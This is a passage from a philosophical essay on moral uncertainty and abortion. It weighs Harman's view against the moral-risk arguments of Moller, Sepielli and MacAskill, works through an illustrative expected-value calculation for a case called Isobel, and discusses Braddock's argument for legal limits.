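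The argument applies most directly to Lockhart, whose rule favors whatever act a person is most confident is permissible. Max is certain that killing is permissible and that holding back is wrong, so the rule requires him to kill. But Guerrero's rule only condemns certain killings. It never requires anyone to kill, and failing to condemn Max is not the same as excusing him. Biebel (2023) lists Guerrero with Harman among philosophers who have claimed that moral ignorance never excuses.

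Harman also attributes a stronger claim to Moller than he makes, since Moller claims only a pro tanto reason. Even if Max's certainty gave him such a reason to kill, his victims' lives could easily outweigh it, so he would still be doing what he shouldn't and would have no excuse. Harman could reply that it is bad enough if Moller's view gives Max any reason to kill, or Bob any reason to refuse Sue. That seems right, but it is a different objection from the one about blame.

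Moller also doesn't always tie risk to what the agent believes. His argument from hindsight implies that people can run a moral risk without noticing it, as Newton may have done on his slave ship. This makes Moller less of an Uncertaintist than Harman supposes. But he adds that it could be a mistake to blame people who lacked the sensitivity to notice such a risk, which is close to the excuse that Harman rejects. He also criticizes Sally from her own point of view, which makes her credences matter.

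### Replies to the first premise

Uncertaintists can deny that their view excuses Max. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, asks why there couldn't be several kinds of subjective rightness, only some of which excuse. An act could then be right relative to someone's moral beliefs without being blameless.

Harman anticipates this reply and says it makes Uncertaintism uninteresting. In her example, Nora knows that scientists agree that the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it isn't. If Nora went only by what Tom says, she should believe him. That is true but uninteresting, because she has no reason to ignore the scientists. Harman thinks it is just as uninteresting to ask what Bob should do if he goes by his moral credences.

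Sepielli agrees about Nora but not about Bob. Someone who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can still make her best attempt at it. He thinks we need a sense of "should" that picks out that attempt, and that it must depend on how likely various moral views are to be true.

Sepielli also thinks a careful person acts on the chance that a moral view is true, which he calls its epistemic probability, and not on the fact that she has some credence in it. Similarly, if you take an umbrella because you think it will rain, your reason is that it will rain, not that you believe it will. Bob has a 10% credence in the view about women's proper role, but Sepielli puts its epistemic probability at "zero or thereabouts," so Bob has no reason to hedge.

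This resolves Bob's case, but Sepielli acknowledges that the figure reflects his own credences. Someone drawn to the conservative view would give a higher figure and might tell Bob to refuse. Someone certain that abortion is permissible would have to say that a worried woman has no reason for caution, however unsure she is.

Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, argues that theories of moral uncertainty should be read as claims about what it is rational to do, and that Harman's argument works only against a small group of theories that nobody defends. The inference from "she did what she should" to "she is not to blame" works only if both claims concern the same kind of "should." A burglar can plan a robbery perfectly rationally and still be to blame for it, so Max can be both rational and guilty. This answers the objection as stated but, like Tarsney's argument, it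 doesn't supply the *moral* reason that Moller has in mind.

### Replies to the second premise

Other replies accept that Uncertaintism excuses some people and argue that it should. Geyer suspects that we blame Max and Gail because we assume that their beliefs are unjustified. He is much less inclined to blame them when he imagines that they grew up where nearly everyone accepted revenge killings, including the wisest people they could have consulted. He also describes Glinda, who is justifiably confident of a false view about abortion. In one version, abortion isn't wrong but she is sure that it is, and giving birth might well kill her and leave her other children without a mother. Geyer thinks we wouldn't blame her for what she does if we thought her belief was justified.

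MacAskill and colleagues agree with Harman that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone. Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he was certain it was right. But they think Susan, who splits the drug between Anne and the chimpanzee, is different because she has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her. Harman would say that someone who misses the features that make an act wrong has cared too little about them. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person who has done her best to find those features has done all we can expect.

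These replies suggest that only justified credences should count, either the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have. Harman notes that both versions give up one of the attractions of Uncertaintism, the thought that people can only go by their own beliefs. She also thinks her argument still works, because Max and Gail might have justified beliefs if they learned their morality from people they had reason to trust, and they would still be to blame. She says a belief can be justified and yet blameworthy, as when a sister has just enough evidence to believe her brother guilty of a serious crime but owes him the benefit of the doubt.

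In the 2011 paper, Harman says she doesn't think such people's beliefs are justified. In her view, being taken in by a bad argument doesn't justify believing its conclusion, and people who know what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong. She calls this claim controversial and doesn't defend it there. If their beliefs are justified after all, she still considers them blameworthy, though morally unlucky because their circumstances have made them worse people.

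Harman's view is harder to accept about abortion than about the Mafia. Suppose the Deprivation Argument is sound, and a woman rejects it after years of study because of a subtle mistake about personal identity. Harman insists that ethics is hard and that careful people often get it wrong, yet on her view this woman may well be to blame for both her belief and her abortion. Sepielli suggests a distinction between failures of cleverness and failures of character, which fits the case better. Someone who accepts a complicated moral theory with a hidden inconsistency has failed in the first way and Bob in the second, and plausibly only the first kind of failure excuses.

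### What an uncertain person is supposed to do

Actualism gives little help to someone who doesn't know which moral view is true. Sepielli complains that it leaves her as uncertain as before, so she can't use it to work out what her best try would be. He also suspects that when the critics of hedging face a serious moral question, they consider how likely each view is and try to take that into account sensibly, as he does.

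MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she will conclude about human and chimpanzee welfare after long reflection. It seems obvious that she should buy it before deciding who gets the drug. But on each view she takes seriously, the best option is to give one patient the whole vial and keep the $5, so it is hard to explain why she should buy the letter unless her moral uncertainty matters.

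Harman's best answer is an analogy with belief. Mary mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one, and so believes something her evidence doesn't support. She shouldn't believe it, even though it meets her own standards, because a correct standard can apply to people who don't recognize it. Harman also considers George, who reasons well but has a 10% credence that his kind of reasoning is bad, because someone he respects has told him so. She finds it plausible that George should be a little less confident in his conclusion. Moller's woman, who worries that she has misjudged a subtle argument, is much more like George than like Mary. But Harman points out that ethics may work differently from belief, and George's doubts affect only what he should think, so his case doesn't establish that such doubts should affect what anyone does.

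Sepielli distinguishes what is right given the true moral theory and the agent's beliefs about the facts from what is right given the probabilities of different moral theories. He thinks there is no further question of which is right overall. As Weatherson stressed, people can also be unsure about rules for hedging, but Sepielli thinks different rules will often agree about a particular choice. On this view, Harman can be right that a woman's doubts don't change what the true morality requires of her, but the woman may still need a way to act on those doubts.

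## Weighing the risk: costs, one-sidedness and a worked calculation

If moral risk is a reason against an act, the next thing to settle is how strong a reason it is. Moller doesn't offer a full theory of this, but he lists five factors that people should take into account, and he says there may be more:

1. How likely the act is to be wrong.
2. How wrong it would be if it were wrong.
3. What it would cost the agent not to do it.
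4. How responsible she is for facing the choice.
5. Whether not doing it would also involve a moral risk.

Changing any of the first three can change the verdict on a case. Frank, for example, would look much less callous if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, or if plan B would ruin him.

The fourth factor, a person's responsibility for her situation, affects how much cost she has to accept. Someone who is responsible often has to bear more to avoid wrongdoing than someone whom a third party put in that situation. This suggests that a woman who is pregnant because of rape would have to bear less for the sake of caution than one who took no precautions, though Moller doesn't discuss such cases here. He does note that the argument applies to men too. If abortion is harder to justify, men have more reason to avoid causing unintended pregnancies and should accept greater costs to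 do so.

### Why the risk seems to fall on one side

The fifth factor limits how far arguments from moral risk can go. They must consider the net risk, which is the risk in acting minus the risk in not acting, and most moral controversies involve plenty of both. Ending the life of a dying infant may be wrong, but so may letting it suffer horribly. Moller thinks vegetarianism and abortion are different. No view seems to forbid avoiding meat, and there is usually little reason to think a woman is morally *required* to have an abortion, since that would mean it was generally wrong to give birth.

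Moller allows some exceptions. He calls the argument from risk "weak or silent" in cases where another child might cause other people in the community to starve, or might have a condition so terrible that its life would not be worth living. But he sets a demanding standard for showing that giving birth carries an equal moral risk. Because the Deprivation Argument implies that abortion is about as bad as killing an innocent person, one would have to show that having the child was comparably wrong.

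Early motherhood shatters a young woman's life much more often. Moller counts this as a cost, under the third factor, not the fifth. The burdens may give her the option of an abortion, but not a moral reason to have one. He compares her to a parent who ruins his own life to give his child a small pleasure. Such a parent, Moller writes, "might be crazy but he's not immoral."

In a footnote, Weatherson mentions a way to resist this. Suppose Agnes's life would go significantly worse if she became a parent again soon, and people have a moral duty not to make their own lives much worse without sufficient reason. Then continuing the pregnancy could also be wrong, so she would have no safe option. Weatherson doesn't find this very compelling, because it seems odd to call people immoral for making heroic sacrifices. But he admits he has no strong argument for giving the view zero credence.

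That admission matters more for Moller than for Weatherson, because Moller thinks people should take account of views they think are probably false. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results for everyone, including the agent, raises the same problem for him. He concedes that consequentialists might have trouble agreeing that a woman's burdens give her no moral reason to have an abortion, and says that this counts against consequentialism. Even if it does, a woman who gives consequentialism some credence can't ignore it for that reason, just as she can't ignore the Deprivation Argument because she has found an objection to it.

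She may also have duties to other people. Braddock (2025), in *If abortion substantially risks homicide, it should be illegal*, cites a large American study in which 74% of women seeking abortions said that a baby would dramatically change their lives. That answer covered effects on education, careers and the ability to care for other children or dependents. Looking after the children one already has is an ordinary moral obligation rather than a cost to the agent in Moller's sense.

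This means that continuing a pregnancy isn't always certain to be permissible. But it doesn't make the burdens larger, so a woman who has already counted them in full as costs would be counting them twice if she added them again as moral reasons.

### Isobel's choice

In a 2012 blog post, MacAskill argued from moral risk that one ought not to have an abortion for reasons of convenience. Even if it is probably permissible, he wrote, one shouldn't be certain of that, and if it is wrong, it is in the same ballpark as murder. A commenter objected that he shouldn't be certain that driving to school at 20 mph won't kill anyone, but he doesn't have to give up the school run. Ruling something out requires a reasonable chance of disaster, which a lack of certainty doesn't establish.

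MacAskill and colleagues set out the argument more carefully before explaining why they think it is too simple. In their example, Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant. She thinks it is pretty unlikely that a fetus at that stage has a right to life, but she isn't sure. She can have an abortion, or she can have the child and give it up for adoption, with the considerable burdens of pregnancy, childbirth and separation.

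| Option | Fetuses have a right to life | Fetuses have no right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Have the abortion | Very gravely wrong | Permissible |
| Give the child up for adoption | Permissible | Significant personal cost |

Adoption would *dominate* abortion if it were at least as good in both columns and better in one, but Isobel's prudential reasons favor abortion in the second column. So she has to weigh the columns against each other.

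The argument is that Isobel should weigh what she could lose against the wrong she might do, as a driver would. Julia could speed round a blind corner and get to work slightly earlier. Probably nobody is crossing, but if someone is, she will severely injure them, so she should slow down. Isobel has far more to lose by being careful than Julia does, but the possible wrong is also much greater. So unless Isobel is extremely confident that the fetus has no right to life, it seems she should continue the pregnancy. Lockhart thought that if an argument like this was sound, much of what philosophers say about the morality of abortion was unnecessary for practical purposes.

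### An illustrative calculation

A calculation of Isobel's choice, using invented numbers, helps show what the argument depends on. Let *p* be her credence that the abortion would be gravely wrong, *W* how bad that wrong would be, and *C* the burden on her of continuing the pregnancy, measured on the same scale as *W*. That burden is the same whether or not the fetus has a right to life, so weighing each outcome by its probability favors continuing the pregnancy when *pW* is greater than *C*.

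If *W* is 1,000 and *C* is 50, the threshold is 50/1,000, or 5%. A woman with a credence of 10% should continue the pregnancy, and one with a credence of 4% need not. If there is also a chance *q* that continuing would be wrong, and *V* is how bad that would be, then *pW* has to exceed *C* + *qV*.

| Case | Risk in abortion (*pW*) | Cost and risk in continuing (*C* + *qV*) | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
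| *p* = 10%, *W* = 1,000, no counter-risk | 100 | 50 | Continuing |
| *p* = 10%, *W* = 300, no counter-risk | 30 | 50 | Abortion |
| *p* = 10%, *W* = 1,000, *q* = 10%, *V* = 600 | 100 | 50 + 60 = 110 | Abortion |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *W*. Someone who thinks that wrongly killing a person is a hundred times as bad as going through an unwanted pregnancy gets a threshold of 1%, and may find it hard to be confident enough to fall below it. But *W* may be less than the wrong of killing an adult. According to *The Unethical Texas Heartbeat Law* (2022), an article criticizing a Texas abortion ban, the most popular view among the public is that a fetus gains moral status gradually, so later abortions need much stronger justification. On that view, *W* is much smaller at eight weeks than at twenty. Most abortions take place in the first trimester, so Isobel is an unusual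 example.

A woman also has to estimate *p* herself. The Deprivation Argument alone depends on four disputed steps: its account of why killing is wrong, the fetus's identity with the later child, the size of the fetus's loss, and the failure of Thomson's objection. If she gives each step a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent, *p* is about 6%, just above the 5% threshold. If she gives each step 0.45, *p* is about 4%, which is below the threshold and changes the verdict. Few people can tell a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.45 by introspection. Counting the other arguments against abortion would raise *p*.

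Moller warns against giving the first two factors "an artificial degree of precision." It isn't clear whether the strength of the reason rises linearly with the probability or the gravity of the wrong, or how to interpret the probabilities. He replies that ordinary cases, such as a risky investment, have the same problems. That is partly true, but an investor can measure her gains and losses in money. Isobel has to compare a possible violation of someone's right to life with months of her own life, neither of which has a market price.

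### Other moral questions that bear on abortion

MacAskill and colleagues give two reasons why moral uncertainty doesn't lead directly to a conclusion about abortion. One is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously has to consider her uncertainty about every moral question her choice involves, and the answers to those questions interact.

Some of these questions belong to population ethics, which is about when it is good or bad to bring new people into existence. On critical-level views, it is bad to create someone whose wellbeing would fall below a certain level, even if that person's life would be worth living. If Isobel expects her child's life to fall below that level, a consequentialist view of this kind implies that she should not have the child. Someone who thinks the world is overpopulated, or who worries that another person would harm the environment or animals, also has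 a moral reason against having a child. Anti-natalists think the bad things in life outweigh the good, and they accept that having a child is almost always wrong, a conclusion Moller treated as a reductio. Other views add to the case against abortion because they imply that it is good to create a person with a happy life.

These views show that continuing a pregnancy carries some moral risk, but I doubt that this risk usually balances the risk of abortion. Creating a life slightly below the critical level may be only slightly bad, which falls far short of Moller's bar. Views about creating people also apply most naturally if the fetus isn't yet anyone. If it already has a right to life, the question of whether to create it no longer arises, although worries about overpopulation and the environment would remain.

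The other interaction is with duties to the poor. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. Carrying a child to term and arranging an adoption take time and money that could help the poor. So if Singer is right and the fetus has no right to life, Isobel may be required to have the abortion and use what she saves to help them. But this is a counter-risk only if she would give the money away, and she would save much less by avoiding pregnancy and adoption than by avoiding eighteen years of raising a child.

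### Comparing what is at stake on different views

The second reason concerns intertheoretic comparisons, which are judgments of how much is at stake on one moral view relative to another. Suppose that ordinary morality regards killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. Isobel gives some credence to the view that they are equally bad. There are two natural ways to put that view on the same scale:

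| Act | Ordinary morality | Letting die is as bad as killing | Killing is only as bad as letting die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Let one person die | −1 | −1,000 | −1 |

In the middle column, letting die is far worse than people usually suppose. If Isobel gives that version a credence of 10%, and the resources she would save by having an abortion would prevent one death, the counter-risk is 100, which equals the whole risk in abortion in the first row of the illustrative calculation. If she gives the same credence to the version in the last column, the counter-risk is only 0.1. On both versions, killing and letting die are equally bad, so she can't use the plausibility of that equality to choose between them.

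MacAskill and colleagues think that people can reasonably accept either comparison, and that how much credence to give each is largely a question for ordinary moral argument. If someone splits her credence between them, the version with higher stakes will tend to determine what she should do. They find this plausible up to a point, but if her credence in that version is very small, they worry about fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous wrong overrides everything else.

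They argue that one can't get from moral uncertainty to a verdict without controversial assumptions about credences and comparisons, not that hedging favors abortion. Once someone has settled her credences and comparisons, at least approximately, she can use their theory to work out what to do. The need to settle these first undermines Lockhart's hope that people could skip most of the philosophy.

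In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) offers a counterexample to the rule that a morally uncertain person should maximize expected moral value, and to a larger family of such rules. He suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that Nissan-Rozen's argument relies on a dominance principle that people should reject if they are unsure how averse to risk morality requires them to be. If Nissan-Rozen is right about comparisons, Isobel's *W* and *V* may have no common scale, in which case the calculation can't be done. Moller's weaker claim might survive, since a risk could still count against an act even if nobody could say exactly how much.

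Another recent objection is that the dominant views about hedging ask too much and leave no room for going beyond the call of duty. Joe Horton and Jacob Ross make this argument in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (2025), which PhilArchive lists as citing Moller's paper. They propose instead that people should maximize expected utility relative to any preferences that it is permissible to have. The abstract doesn't mention abortion, but if it is permissible for Isobel to give her own life either more or less weight, either choice could be permissible on the same credences.

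### Recent arguments and the law

Moller is reluctant to extend his argument to legislation. A woman who continues her pregnancy to avoid moral risk bears the burden herself, whereas a legislator who bans abortion imposes it on many other women. If abortion is permissible, imposing that burden would be deeply wrong, so the legislator faces a serious moral risk either way. Weatherson agrees with him about this.

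Matthew Braddock (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Do Not Risk Homicide* that abortion after ten weeks is wrong because the fetus by then has a more than one in five chance of being a person with a right to life. He cites widespread disagreement among experts and the public, which Moller was careful not to rely on. He also cites the similarity between fetuses and premature newborns, and the fact that women commonly grieve for a miscarriage as the loss of a child.

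In the 2025 article, Braddock argues that legislators should therefore ban most abortions after ten weeks, with an exception to save the mother's life, moderate penalties for providers and a presumption against prosecuting women. He grants that a ban may be a serious injustice, and even that abortion may be more likely permissible than not. But he thinks a 20% chance of death is worse than an 80% chance of moderate hardship. He calls the hardships moderate because most women recover from them, can still get an abortion before ten weeks, and can place the child with someone else. He puts the chance of dying from pregnancy at about one in 10,000 in countries with good health care.

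His figure of one in five is the chance that the fetus is a person, but he needs the chance that abortion is an unjust killing. These are the same only if Thomson is certainly wrong. A legislator who thinks she is as likely to be right as wrong should cut the figure from 20% to 10%. Braddock argues that her violinist is a poor analogy, because disconnecting him lets him die, whereas most abortions after ten weeks kill. He prefers the case of a conjoined twin who could safely separate from her sister in nine months, but whose sister would bleed to death if they separated now. It does seem wrong for the twin not to wait. But neither twin has a prior claim to the body they share, and Thomson's argument depends on the woman's claim to her own body.

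Braddock also gives weight to the number of deaths a ban might prevent, which he puts at more than 100,000 a year in the United States. But nearly every abortion prevented also means a woman continuing a pregnancy she didn't want, so the hardships increase with the number of possible killings prevented, and the two still have to be compared in a single case. Adoption may not reduce the hardship much in practice. In the study he uses to show that legal limits prevent abortions, 70% of the women turned away carried the pregnancy to term and kept the baby.
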